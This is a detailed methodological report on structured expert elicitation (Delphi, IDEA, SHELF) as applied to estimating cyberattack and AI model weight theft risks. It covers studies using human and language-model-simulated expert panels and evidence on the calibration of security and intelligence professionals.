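Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first account of the Delphi method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They had asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American industry. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a factor of 100, and their last from 167 to 360, a factor of about two.

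Dalkey and Helmer wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from a group of experts. The experts' answers moved much closer together, but nobody ever found out whether they were right.

### Accuracy or conformity?

The narrower range is not evidence of accuracy, because people would also produce it just by moving towards the median. Suppose five experts put the chance that a criminal group can get an agent hired by an AI developer at 5, 10, 15, 60 and 70 percent. After learning that the median is 15, each moves halfway towards it, which makes their new answers 10, 12.5, 15, 37.5 and 42.5 percent. The range has halved, but the median is still 15, so the group's judgment is as accurate as before. A reader who saw only the second round would think the experts agreed much more than they did.

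Dalkey's experiments used questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The participants, mostly students, often gave first answers that differed by a factor of 10,000. After seeing the median and quartiles of the group's answers, they moved their own answers towards the median. More often than not, the new median was more accurate, although the improvement was small.

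How far people moved their answers depended on their distance from both the median and the true answer. Nobody had told them the true answer, so conformity alone can't explain this. It's probably because people who know something about the subject keep their answers, while those who are guessing change theirs. Real groups therefore probably both learn and conform, and nobody can tell how much of each happened in the bomb study.

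Dalkey also found that the group's error was larger on average when the first answers to a question were further apart. Agreement is therefore informative when people reach it independently. After feedback, the procedure itself produces some of the agreement, so researchers should publish the spread of both the first and the final answers.

Sackman (1974), a critic within RAND itself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. His book *Delphi Critique* attributes the method's results to "manipulated group suggestion". Most of the experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed came later, so his claim that the method was unvalidated is weaker now. His criticism about suggestion still applies whenever researchers present a narrow final range as proof that the experts are right.

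A second panel may also give a different answer, even when the members of the first agree. Lorenz and Fritz compared two human panels' estimates of cybersecurity risks involving AI and found that they differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, nearly the width of one band on RAND's feasibility scale.

### What reasons add to numbers

An expert who learns only that the group's median is 15 percent doesn't know why the others chose their numbers. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared three ways of asking people the same questions again. Some participants answered again without new information, some first saw the group's means and medians, and some first saw other people's reasons without any averages.

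Accuracy improved most among participants who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other participants tended to make larger changes, but these did not generally make them more accurate. In two earlier studies by other researchers, groups that received feedback did no better than groups that only answered again, or did worse. Feedback in such experiments has mostly been averages alone.

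Suppose the two experts who answered 60 and 70 percent in the example had investigated cases in which gangs placed an agent in a company. If the other three learned this, they might raise their answers to 35, 40 and 45 percent, while the two investigators settled on 60 and 65. The median would then be 45 percent instead of 15. On RAND's scale the score would rise from 1 to 3, enough to move protection against this attack from SL4 to SL3. If the experts had seen only each other's numbers, the two investigators would have felt pressure to move toward the lower answers, despite having the only direct evidence in the group.

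The classical Delphi procedure adds to this pressure. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which only experts whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them. A busy expert can avoid writing an explanation by moving their answer into the middle half. Experts already there may agree for different reasons, which they never have to explain. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, which is harder when some of the reasons are secret.

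### What interviews are good for

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a list of topics but can change the order, follow up on an answer or skip a question. This is useful while researchers are still working out what to ask. If an expert thinks bribery would be easy, a questionnaire would record only a rating, but an interviewer can ask which company the expert has in mind. If it is a small start-up, the researchers know that their question needs to define the target more clearly.

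The same freedom makes the answers hard to compare. If one expert talks about bribery for 20 minutes and another mentions it in passing, the researchers have one detailed opinion and one vague one, with no common scale for comparing them. An interviewer can also influence the answers unintentionally. For example, an interviewer who has heard a striking story about a bribed engineer may raise bribery earlier and more often with the next expert.

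Researchers can get both reasons and numbers by ending every interview with the same short written questionnaire. Each expert would give a percentage and a range for the same attacks, in the same order, before hearing anyone else's answer.

### Do meetings improve the estimates?

Experts who meet can correct each other immediately. If someone proposes copying the weights through a port that the servers don't have, a hardware specialist can say so and everybody can revise their estimates. In a Delphi study, the correction would have to wait for the next round.

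But people also defer to rank. A junior engineer may know that colleagues share passwords and still not contradict the head of security. This deference is a problem if the most respected people are not reliably the most accurate, as in the Australian and New Zealand workshops on expert status.

Dalkey compared the two approaches directly. Two groups of five graduate students took turns discussing questions face to face and answering questionnaires in separate cubicles. The group using questionnaires was more accurate on 13 of 20 questions, and the group in discussion on seven. This is weak evidence, since 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

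In a second experiment, 23 people estimated alone, then saw the group's median and quartiles and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in small groups and gave a third estimate.

| Effect on the accuracy of the group's median | After seeing the median and quartiles | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 8 questions | 9 questions |
| No change | 8 questions | 3 questions |
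| Less accurate | 4 questions | 8 questions |

Discussion changed more of the answers, but almost as often for the worse as for the better.

Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could use any method they liked were more accurate on two. When the groups then met to discuss a few of the indicators, discussion worsened seven of the Delphi groups' nine forecasts but improved six of the other groups' nine. Perhaps the Delphi groups had already shared most of what they knew, so meeting added little except social pressure.

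In 1999, Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the results of the published experiments.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average of people who do not interact | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| An ordinary discussion group | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

The first result is weaker than the 12 to 2 split suggests. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time if the two approaches were equally good, but Rowe and Wright explain in their later chapter that only five of the 12 studies reported significant improvements, and two of those may have used the same data. Five more found improvements that were inconsistent or too small to be significant, and the other two found them only under certain conditions.

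In one of those two studies, Delphi rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would, and feasibility ratings are about whether an attack succeeds. In the other, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on those outside it. A panel with only one supply chain specialist may therefore get worse at rating supply chain attacks as the rounds go on.

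Fewer studies compare Delphi with ordinary groups, and a split of at least 5 to 1 would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. Another study found Delphi better for almanac questions and ordinary discussion better for forecasts. Delphi is still a reasonable choice over an unstructured meeting, since most comparisons favour it and it gives quieter experts an equal say. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured procedures.

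### Two procedures that combine private estimates with discussion

In the nominal group technique, experts estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of this technique with Delphi. It did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in the other three. Researchers can therefore let experts meet without an obvious loss of accuracy, as long as the experts write down their estimates alone.

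The IDEA protocol follows the same sequence in more detail. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate:

1. **Investigate:** The experts clarify what the question means, look for evidence and answer privately. For a quantity, each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
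2. **Discuss:** The experts see everyone's answers under code names. With a facilitator's help, they compare evidence, look for reasons why answers might be wrong and check that they all understood the question in the same way.
3. **Estimate:** Each expert answers again in private. They do not have to agree.
4. **Aggregate:** The researchers combine the second answers mathematically, usually by taking the mean.

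The first step asks for a range before a middle value because, as Rowe and Wright note, people who name the middle value first tend to stay too close to it when they give the range.

Since experts choose their own level of confidence, the researchers have to put the ranges on a common footing before combining them. If B is the best estimate, L and U are the lower and upper limits, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the adjusted limits are:

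- Lower: B − (B − L) × S ÷ C
- Upper: B + (U − B) × S ÷ C

Suppose an expert estimates that 40 of 100 bribery operations would succeed and is 50 percent confident that the number is between 20 and 60. Rescaling the range to a common confidence level of 80 percent widens it to 8 to 72. The rescaling is approximate, but without it a cautious expert's wide range could not be compared with a bold expert's narrow one.

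The study of the Great Barrier Reef that compared ways of recruiting experts also tested the IDEA protocol. Participants worked remotely in eight groups and estimated 14 quantities that became known later. The pooled group estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second answers were better than the first. But everyone used the protocol, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from answering twice.

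The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, ends with an agreed judgment instead of an average:

1. The facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence and trains them in judging probabilities.
2. Each expert privately writes down plausible limits for the quantity, then a median and quartiles.
3. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.
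4. The experts discuss why the curves differ.
5. The group agrees on one curve that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion.
6. The facilitator reads out what the curve implies, such as a 10 percent chance that more than 60 of 100 operations succeed. If the experts don't believe this, they adjust the curve.

The imaginary observer makes agreement easier because nobody has to give up their own opinion. But people still reach that agreement by persuading each other in person, so a confident speaker can influence the result more than in IDEA. Researchers can check for this by comparing the final curve with the private ones. If the final curve is close to the most senior person's and far from the rest, they should look in the record for an argument that justifies it.

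### Three kinds of anonymity

"Anonymous" can mean that experts' identities are hidden from each other, from readers or from the researchers. The two RAND studies differed mainly in what they hid from readers.

| Hidden from | 2024 study of weights | 2026 study of know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | Not at the workshops, though the first interviews were separate | Not at the workshop, though participants had first filled in worksheets alone |
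| Readers | Optional: 18 contributors agreed to be named | Yes: no names, and the Chatham House Rule for the workshop |
| The researchers | No, at least in interviews and workshops | No, at least in interviews and at the workshop |

In a Delphi study, by definition, the experts are anonymous to each other. This lets an engineer contradict a manager, and it makes others judge an argument without knowing who made it. But they also can't tell whether a claim about hardware comes from a hardware specialist. The facilitator can solve this by attaching a field of work to each comment, if the panel is large enough that this doesn't identify anyone. The Chatham House Rule doesn't make participants anonymous to each other, because everyone in the room sees who is speaking.

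Keeping experts' names from readers helps them speak frankly about an employer's weak defences or a former agency's methods. It also gives them less reason to be careful, because nobody outside the study can connect them with a bad estimate. Dalkey found the "sharing of responsibility" in a Delphi study refreshing and thought it freed people from their inhibitions. That helps experts who are afraid to report an embarrassing weakness, but also those who want to exaggerate a threat.

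Letting contributors choose whether to be named, as RAND did in 2024, tells readers who some of them were but not who supported which score, so it adds little accountability for any single rating. RAND and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) could both have published each expert's ratings under a code, such as "expert 7", without revealing more about the person. Readers could then see whether one expert rated everything high, or whether a score depended on two people. Adding a profession to the code would be riskier, because other participants could easily recognise the 2026 panel's only supply chain specialist.

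Hiding experts' identities from the researchers best protects those whose employers have forbidden them to take part. But the researchers then can't check qualifications, ask what an answer meant or notice that one person has replied twice. A trusted third party can verify each expert's background, issue a code and keep the list of names. If experts use the same code in later studies, researchers can still compare each expert's predictions with what happens.

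## What have Delphi studies in cybersecurity produced?

Two 2025 studies based on the Delphi method produced percentages for the individual steps of a cyberattack, which RAND's matrix lacks. Experts gave their estimates privately in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They estimated how much AI helps criminals, not how likely anyone is to steal model weights. Each study had nine participants or fewer, the answers varied widely, and nobody has yet compared them with real attacks. A third study replaced the experts with language models. The models did well on questions with known answers, but that is weak evidence that they can judge operations by states.

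### A pilot on one step of an attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group is to create working malware with a language model's help. In the scenario, the group has already used deceptive emails to get into a large American company. As a baseline, the experts received professional forecasters' estimate that the chance without AI was 25 percent.

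The experts also needed to know how capable the language model was, so the researchers described its ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Each task's difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five tasks, with times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest task the model could solve.

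Nine of the 20 people invited attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of them left after the first hour. The researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. Their table of individual answers therefore covers seven experts on the first two tasks and five on the third and fourth. One participant, Pierre-François Gimenez, also co-wrote the study.

The experts worked in two separate groups, following the IDEA protocol. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise. These are the average answers, calculated from the published table:

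| Fastest human solution of the hardest task | Group A, first answer | Group A, second answer | Group B, first answer | Group B, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |

Discussion helped with the easiest task. One member of group B first answered 75 percent, far above everyone else, and then moved to 30 percent. The first answer probably came from a misunderstanding that the others cleared up.

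On the 244-minute task, discussion narrowed the range of answers within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A's first answers ranged from 40 to 60 percent, and its second from 55 to 60 percent. Both remaining members of group B settled on 33 percent.

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a language model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B argued that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Either argument could be right. If the researchers had put everyone in one group, they might have seen only one of the two results, with little sign that another was possible. On RAND's scale, group A's answer would score 3 and group B's would score 2.

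(These are the two human panels mentioned in the previous section. On the harder tasks, one had only three members and the other two.)

Murray and colleagues combined both groups' answers and estimated that the language models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. Some participants said seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had tempted them to raise their answer each time. Others asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had, which the question didn't specify.

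### From one step to whole attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach to nine complete attack scenarios and used RAND's operational capacity classes to describe the attackers.

| Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Redirecting invoice payments after a phishing attack |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords; breaking in and selling the access |
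| OC3 | Overloading a company's online services; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotaging a regional power company; sabotaging a much larger one |
| OC5 | Stealing designs and source code from a weapons manufacturer |

Each scenario has its own risk model, which uses the same formula:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

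RAND's feasibility ratings correspond only to the third factor.

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using industry reports and past cases, and had a cybersecurity expert review the result. For ransomware against a small company, they split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK. The probability for each step is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
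|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% |
| Exploring the network and sending the data out, combined | About 72% |

The last figure can be calculated from the others and the published total. Multiplying all of them gives 6.4 percent, even though each step has at least a 50 percent chance.

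The researchers assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Of these 2,000 attempts, 128 succeed. Each success costs the victim about $815,000, which includes $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000. The ransom figure assumes that 30 percent of victims pay $550,000 each and the rest pay nothing. The researchers rounded the harm per successful attack to $0.8 million, which gives a total of $102 million a year.

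They could then check whether the result was plausible. The result implies that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they estimated to be doing this work earned as much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. A company that traces cryptocurrency payments put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million. The similarity of the two totals doesn't confirm the individual steps, since errors in two of them could cancel out, but the comparison would have exposed an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100.

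### What nine experts added

The researchers next asked how AI would change these numbers. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The questions covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company.

The scenario has ten factors that AI might change, and the experts estimated each of them for five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in the IDEA format, with a reason for each, and then did it all again in a second round. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the experts completed both rounds in their own time because there were so many estimates. Between rounds, they met in an online workshop led by people with a strong record in forecasting.

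The capability levels again came from benchmark tasks, some from Cybench and others from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. But they also expressed real differences of opinion at the workshop. Some thought AI would bring in new criminal groups. Others replied that technical skill wasn't the main obstacle, because established ransomware operators only work with people they trust, and one operator had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Some also thought AI would let existing groups attack more often, while others thought the groups would hold back to avoid attracting attention.

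The experts also disagreed about ransom negotiations. They had to judge from hacking puzzles whether AI would make criminals more persuasive, and many found it hard to draw any conclusion.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that most colleagues disagree has some reason to be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts made this adjustment and others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as high, although AI was supposed to help the attackers.

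The study doesn't report how much the answers changed between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz later analysed the individual answers and found that a measure of the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The experts were still far from agreement.

For the most capable AI, the experts' median answers in the second round were 30 criminal groups, up from ten, and 400 attempts per group, up from 200. That would mean 12,000 attacks a year instead of 2,000. If the chance of success and the harm per attack stayed the same, the yearly harm would rise from $102 million to about $610 million. (The researchers used a more elaborate calculation, which repeatedly draws values from each expert's ranges, so this is only a rough illustration.)

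### The eight scenarios that no panel rated

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers tested this method on the scenario the human panel had rated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

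The simulated experts' estimates also produced very wide ranges once all the factors were combined. For ransomware against small companies, with the best AI of late 2025, 90 percent of the simulated results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year.

In the OC5 scenario, the one most similar to weight theft, a state steals designs and source code. Its estimated harm was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without it, one of the strangest results. The researchers give two explanations. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled spies and slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. If the baseline includes a small chance of enormous harm and the new range doesn't, the average falls even when the best guess stays the same. Because the second explanation has nothing to do with espionage, a developer shouldn't take the result as evidence that AI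 makes states less dangerous.

The researchers themselves advise against using the exact numbers from any of the nine risk models to make decisions.

### A panel made entirely of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz used language models for every role in the study. Five copies of a model, each given a description of a different expert to imitate, answered in two rounds, and another copy acted as the facilitator. Repeating the 2025 pilot this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. In the original, each participant who could accept payment received $200.

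To measure accuracy, the researchers used three benchmarks for AI hacking agents, which are language models equipped with tools to carry out attacks:

- **BountyBench:** ten agents, each scored on finding, exploiting and repairing real software flaws.
- **Cybench:** 20 agents, scored on the 40 puzzles.
- **CyberGym:** 23 agents, scored on how many of 1,507 known flaws they could trigger.

The researchers hid one score at a time, showed the panel all the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. They tried this with five language models. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

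The estimates were also well calibrated. The researchers sorted them into ten bands, such as 20 to 30 percent, and compared the average estimate in each band with the average true score. For the two leading models, the typical difference was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. But the simulated experts' ranges were too narrow, containing the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time across the benchmarks.

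Memory of published results probably doesn't explain the accuracy. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for the Cybench scores without showing it any other scores, its average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points.

These tests used only one round of answers, with no feedback or revision. They show that the language models can estimate benchmark scores, but not that a Delphi procedure improves their estimates.

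### Did the simulated experts agree with the human ones?

They agreed well on some questions and badly on others. In the repeat of the pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of human group A by an average of 5 points. But human groups A and B had not resolved their own disagreement and were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from group B by at least 11.6 points.

The differences were much larger for the number of attacks in the ransomware scenario. These are the median answers for the most capable AI:

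| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels had the same information and mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, yet one expected about 19 times as many attacks as the other. Someone who had run only one panel would not have known from its written reasons that another panel could give such a different estimate.

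Giving the copies different backgrounds did little to create a range of opinion, so a panel of five copies is closer to one expert than to five. In the first round, simulated experts based on the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after the feedback. When two different language models simulated the same expert, their answers still differed by 4.4 points after the feedback.

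A simulated expert could also abandon a correct answer to conform to its panel. The worksheet for the ransomware study gave two possible starting points for the size of a ransom, $550,000 for victims who pay and $165,000 averaged over all victims. The human experts used the $550,000 figure, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel used the $165,000 figure. In the Claude panel, the one that used the intended figure estimated $575,000, then cut this to $275,000 after seeing that it was unusually high. Critics of Delphi have found the same pressure to conform in human groups. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts started within 6 percent of $550,000.

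### From benchmark scores to state operations

A panel estimating a missing Cybench score can draw on the scores of 19 other agents on the same puzzles, along with descriptions of each agent. Someone asking a panel about a top-priority state operation against an AI developer can't give it 19 similar operations with known success rates.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the language models without the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, but left the other scores in place. On Cybench and CyberGym, the correlation between estimated and true scores fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The estimates had been accurate because the models could draw on information about which agents were stronger. Public documents contain plenty of that information, but much less about which intelligence services are better at bribing engineers.

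Benchmarks also lack an opponent who reacts, so experts who are good at estimating benchmark scores may still be bad at estimating whether an operation would succeed against a developer that defends itself.

Even on the benchmarks, the panels were least accurate on extreme cases. Their largest errors on CyberGym were for an agent that did better than every agent they had been shown. OC5 operations are extreme by definition, since RAND assumes they use methods years ahead of public knowledge.

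Agreement between the language models and human experts would not solve this problem, because the models learned from published reports that many of the experts have presumably read too. If those reports leave out most successful state operations, both panels could agree on an estimate that is too low.

### Using these methods for weight theft

Researchers who rate attacks on AI developers could easily copy the pilot's two-group design by dividing their experts into two or three separate groups and publishing each group's results. If the groups' scores differ, readers will know that the result depends partly on who spoke to whom. The groups should be larger than those in the pilot, where one person's departure could change the average considerably.

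The full questionnaire is harder to copy because RAND's matrix has 190 cells, almost four times as many as the 50 estimates that each expert made for the ransomware scenario. Most of these cells can change by a point without affecting any requirement, but in 56 of them a one-point change could move a protective measure to a different security level. These are the 28 cells in which a vector first becomes feasible with a score of exactly 2, and the 28 with a score of 1 just before a vector becomes feasible. Researchers could ask for percentages, ranges and reasons for these 56 cells alone, and keep the simpler scores for the rest.

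They could also be more specific about the target. Murray and colleagues decided against detailed attack trees because their scenarios cover thousands of different companies, and no single network could represent them all. But an AI developer that wants to protect its own weights can describe its servers, staff and defences to the experts, if it trusts them with the information.

Language models are useful for testing the questions before human experts see them. The confusion about ransoms was found because the simulated experts recorded their reasoning, and correcting it cost a few dollars. If simulated experts interpret "an average technology company" in three different ways, human experts may too, and it is better to find that out before taking up their time.

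Estimates about weight theft can't be checked against a figure like total ransom payments. Outsiders can add up the payments made to ransomware groups, so an estimate that is far too high or too low will eventually conflict with the record. A state that steals a model's weights and runs them on its own computers may leave no such record.

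## How accurate are security professionals' probability judgments?

No one appears to have tested how well security professionals judge the chances of model weight theft, and there are few tests of their judgments about other attacks. In the clearest test, experts put the chance of success at about 80 percent for attacks that succeeded 33 percent of the time. In related professions, national security officials were badly overconfident in quick surveys, while Canadian intelligence analysts were accurate, and somewhat underconfident, in their official reports. The evidence is therefore too mixed to assume that RAND's experts were overconfident.

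### Measuring accuracy

A single probability estimate can rarely be proved wrong. If an expert gives an attack a 70 percent chance of success and it fails, the expert may have been mistaken or the attacker unlucky. Researchers therefore score many estimates together for calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated expert, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen. Resolution, also called discrimination, is how well the estimates separate events that happen from events that don't.

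The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose two experts judge the same ten staged attacks, four of which succeed. Expert A gives all ten a 40 percent chance. Expert B gives five of them 90 percent, and three of these succeed. B gives the other five 10 percent, and one succeeds. The formula that Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used for intelligence forecasts shows where the two experts differ:

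Brier score = variance − resolution + calibration error

- **Variance** depends only on the events. It is the share that happened times the share that didn't, here 0.4 × 0.6.
- **Resolution** is the average squared distance between the success rate in each group of estimates and the overall success rate.
- **Calibration error** is the average squared distance between each estimate and the success rate in its group.

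| | Variance | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Expert B | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expert B, with 60% and 20% instead of 90% and 10% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |

Expert A is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which attacks to defend against. Expert B knows more but scores slightly worse because B's estimates are too extreme. B's problem is easier to fix, since B only has to be less certain, while A has to learn more about the attacks.

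Ten events are too few to judge either of them. Even if an expert correctly gives each of five attacks a 90 percent chance of success, three or fewer will succeed about 8 percent of the time.

### Experts' predictions for a cyber defence exercise

*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) compared experts' estimates with real attacks in Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which 16 attackers tried to break into the networks of six defending teams. Before the exercise, 15 participants who already knew the networks' layout estimated the chance that an attacker could exploit a software flaw to run code on a machine in one of them. They gave estimates for eight scenarios, which differed in how severe the flaw was, whether the attacker had a user account on the targeted service, and whether the machine blocked a common way of running injected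 code.

The exercise provided data for only one of the eight scenarios. The experts' estimates for it ranged from 50 to 99 percent and averaged 81 percent. The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33 percent, so all 15 experts' estimates were too high. On RAND's scale, the experts' average would score 5 and the actual result 2. Someone who gave each attempt an 80 percent chance would have had a Brier score of 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for someone who knew nothing and always said 50 percent.

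The size of the error is only approximate. In the scenario, the attacker had a user account, but attackers in the exercise did not always have one. This can't explain the whole gap, because the experts' average estimate for the same scenario without an account was 52 percent. The researchers also had to infer the number of attempts from intrusion alarms, and success rates for individual machines varied from 6 to 78 percent.

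The definition of an attack matters even more. Holm and colleagues counted each run of an exploit as an attack, but some experts may have been thinking of a series of attempts with adjusted tools. If a series counts as one attack, the success rate was 100 percent, because the attackers got into every machine at least once, and the experts' estimates were too low. RAND's definition refers to a whole operation, so it is closer to a series of attempts than to a single run.

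A more recent master's thesis, *Developing a common threat scoring system for cyber risk assessment* (2025), suggests a different bias. It used an expert survey, interviews and public breach reports to evaluate a scoring system based on published literature and practitioners' input. The scores tilted towards state attackers, gave too little weight to criminals and insiders, and bunched in the middle of the scale. They may have been less biased towards states than a comparison with public breach reports suggests, because many state operations never appear in those reports.

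### Do experience and self-confidence predict calibration?

The most accurate expert in the exercise, who estimated 50 percent, had 13 years of professional experience and rated their own expertise 3 out of 5. Many of the others looked better qualified by these measures.

Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, examined this more systematically, using four surveys on different areas of cybersecurity with 271 participants in total. People who thought they knew more than others tended to have more experience, but neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. This agrees with the earlier finding from Australia and New Zealand that experts' status was a poor guide to their accuracy.

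Agreement with other experts was more useful. Its correlation with calibration averaged 0.407, so it accounts for roughly 17 percent of the differences in calibration between people. But agreement can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares, and it would have been misleading in the exercise, where the most accurate expert was also the furthest from the average.

Past accuracy is probably a better guide. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events in a two-year tournament, and found that individual forecasters' skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge also predicted accuracy. It therefore makes sense for a panel on weight theft to record each expert's checkable predictions from one study to the next.

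### Overconfident officials, underconfident analysts

Two large sets of data on national security professionals point in opposite directions.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries, mostly military officers, at four colleges for national security staff. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

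Like expert B, the officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by giving every statement a 50 percent probability. They were about as overconfident as members of the public who answered one of the same surveys online.

Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence work, covering about six years. Fifteen analysts in the Canadian government's Middle East and Africa division attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in their internal reports, and two outside specialists later checked what had happened.

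| | Officials in surveys | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Type of judgment | Quick answers, mostly about current facts | Forecasts in official reports |
| Number of judgments | 63,130 | 1,514 |
| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Main error | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |

The Canadian forecasts happened to have the same variance as the ten attacks in the example, 0.24. Their resolution was 0.182, or 76 percent of the variance, compared with 17 percent for expert B. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the figure for the best political experts was about 20 percent. The Canadian analysts' calibration error was only 0.016, and most of it arose because their estimates were not extreme enough. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

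Mandel and Barnes left out about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, and another group of forecasts because the analysts had used words too vague to convert into numbers. The Brier score stayed below 0.10 when either group was added with neutral values, so these omissions don't explain the good result. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". It again found good calibration, good resolution and underconfidence, and no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

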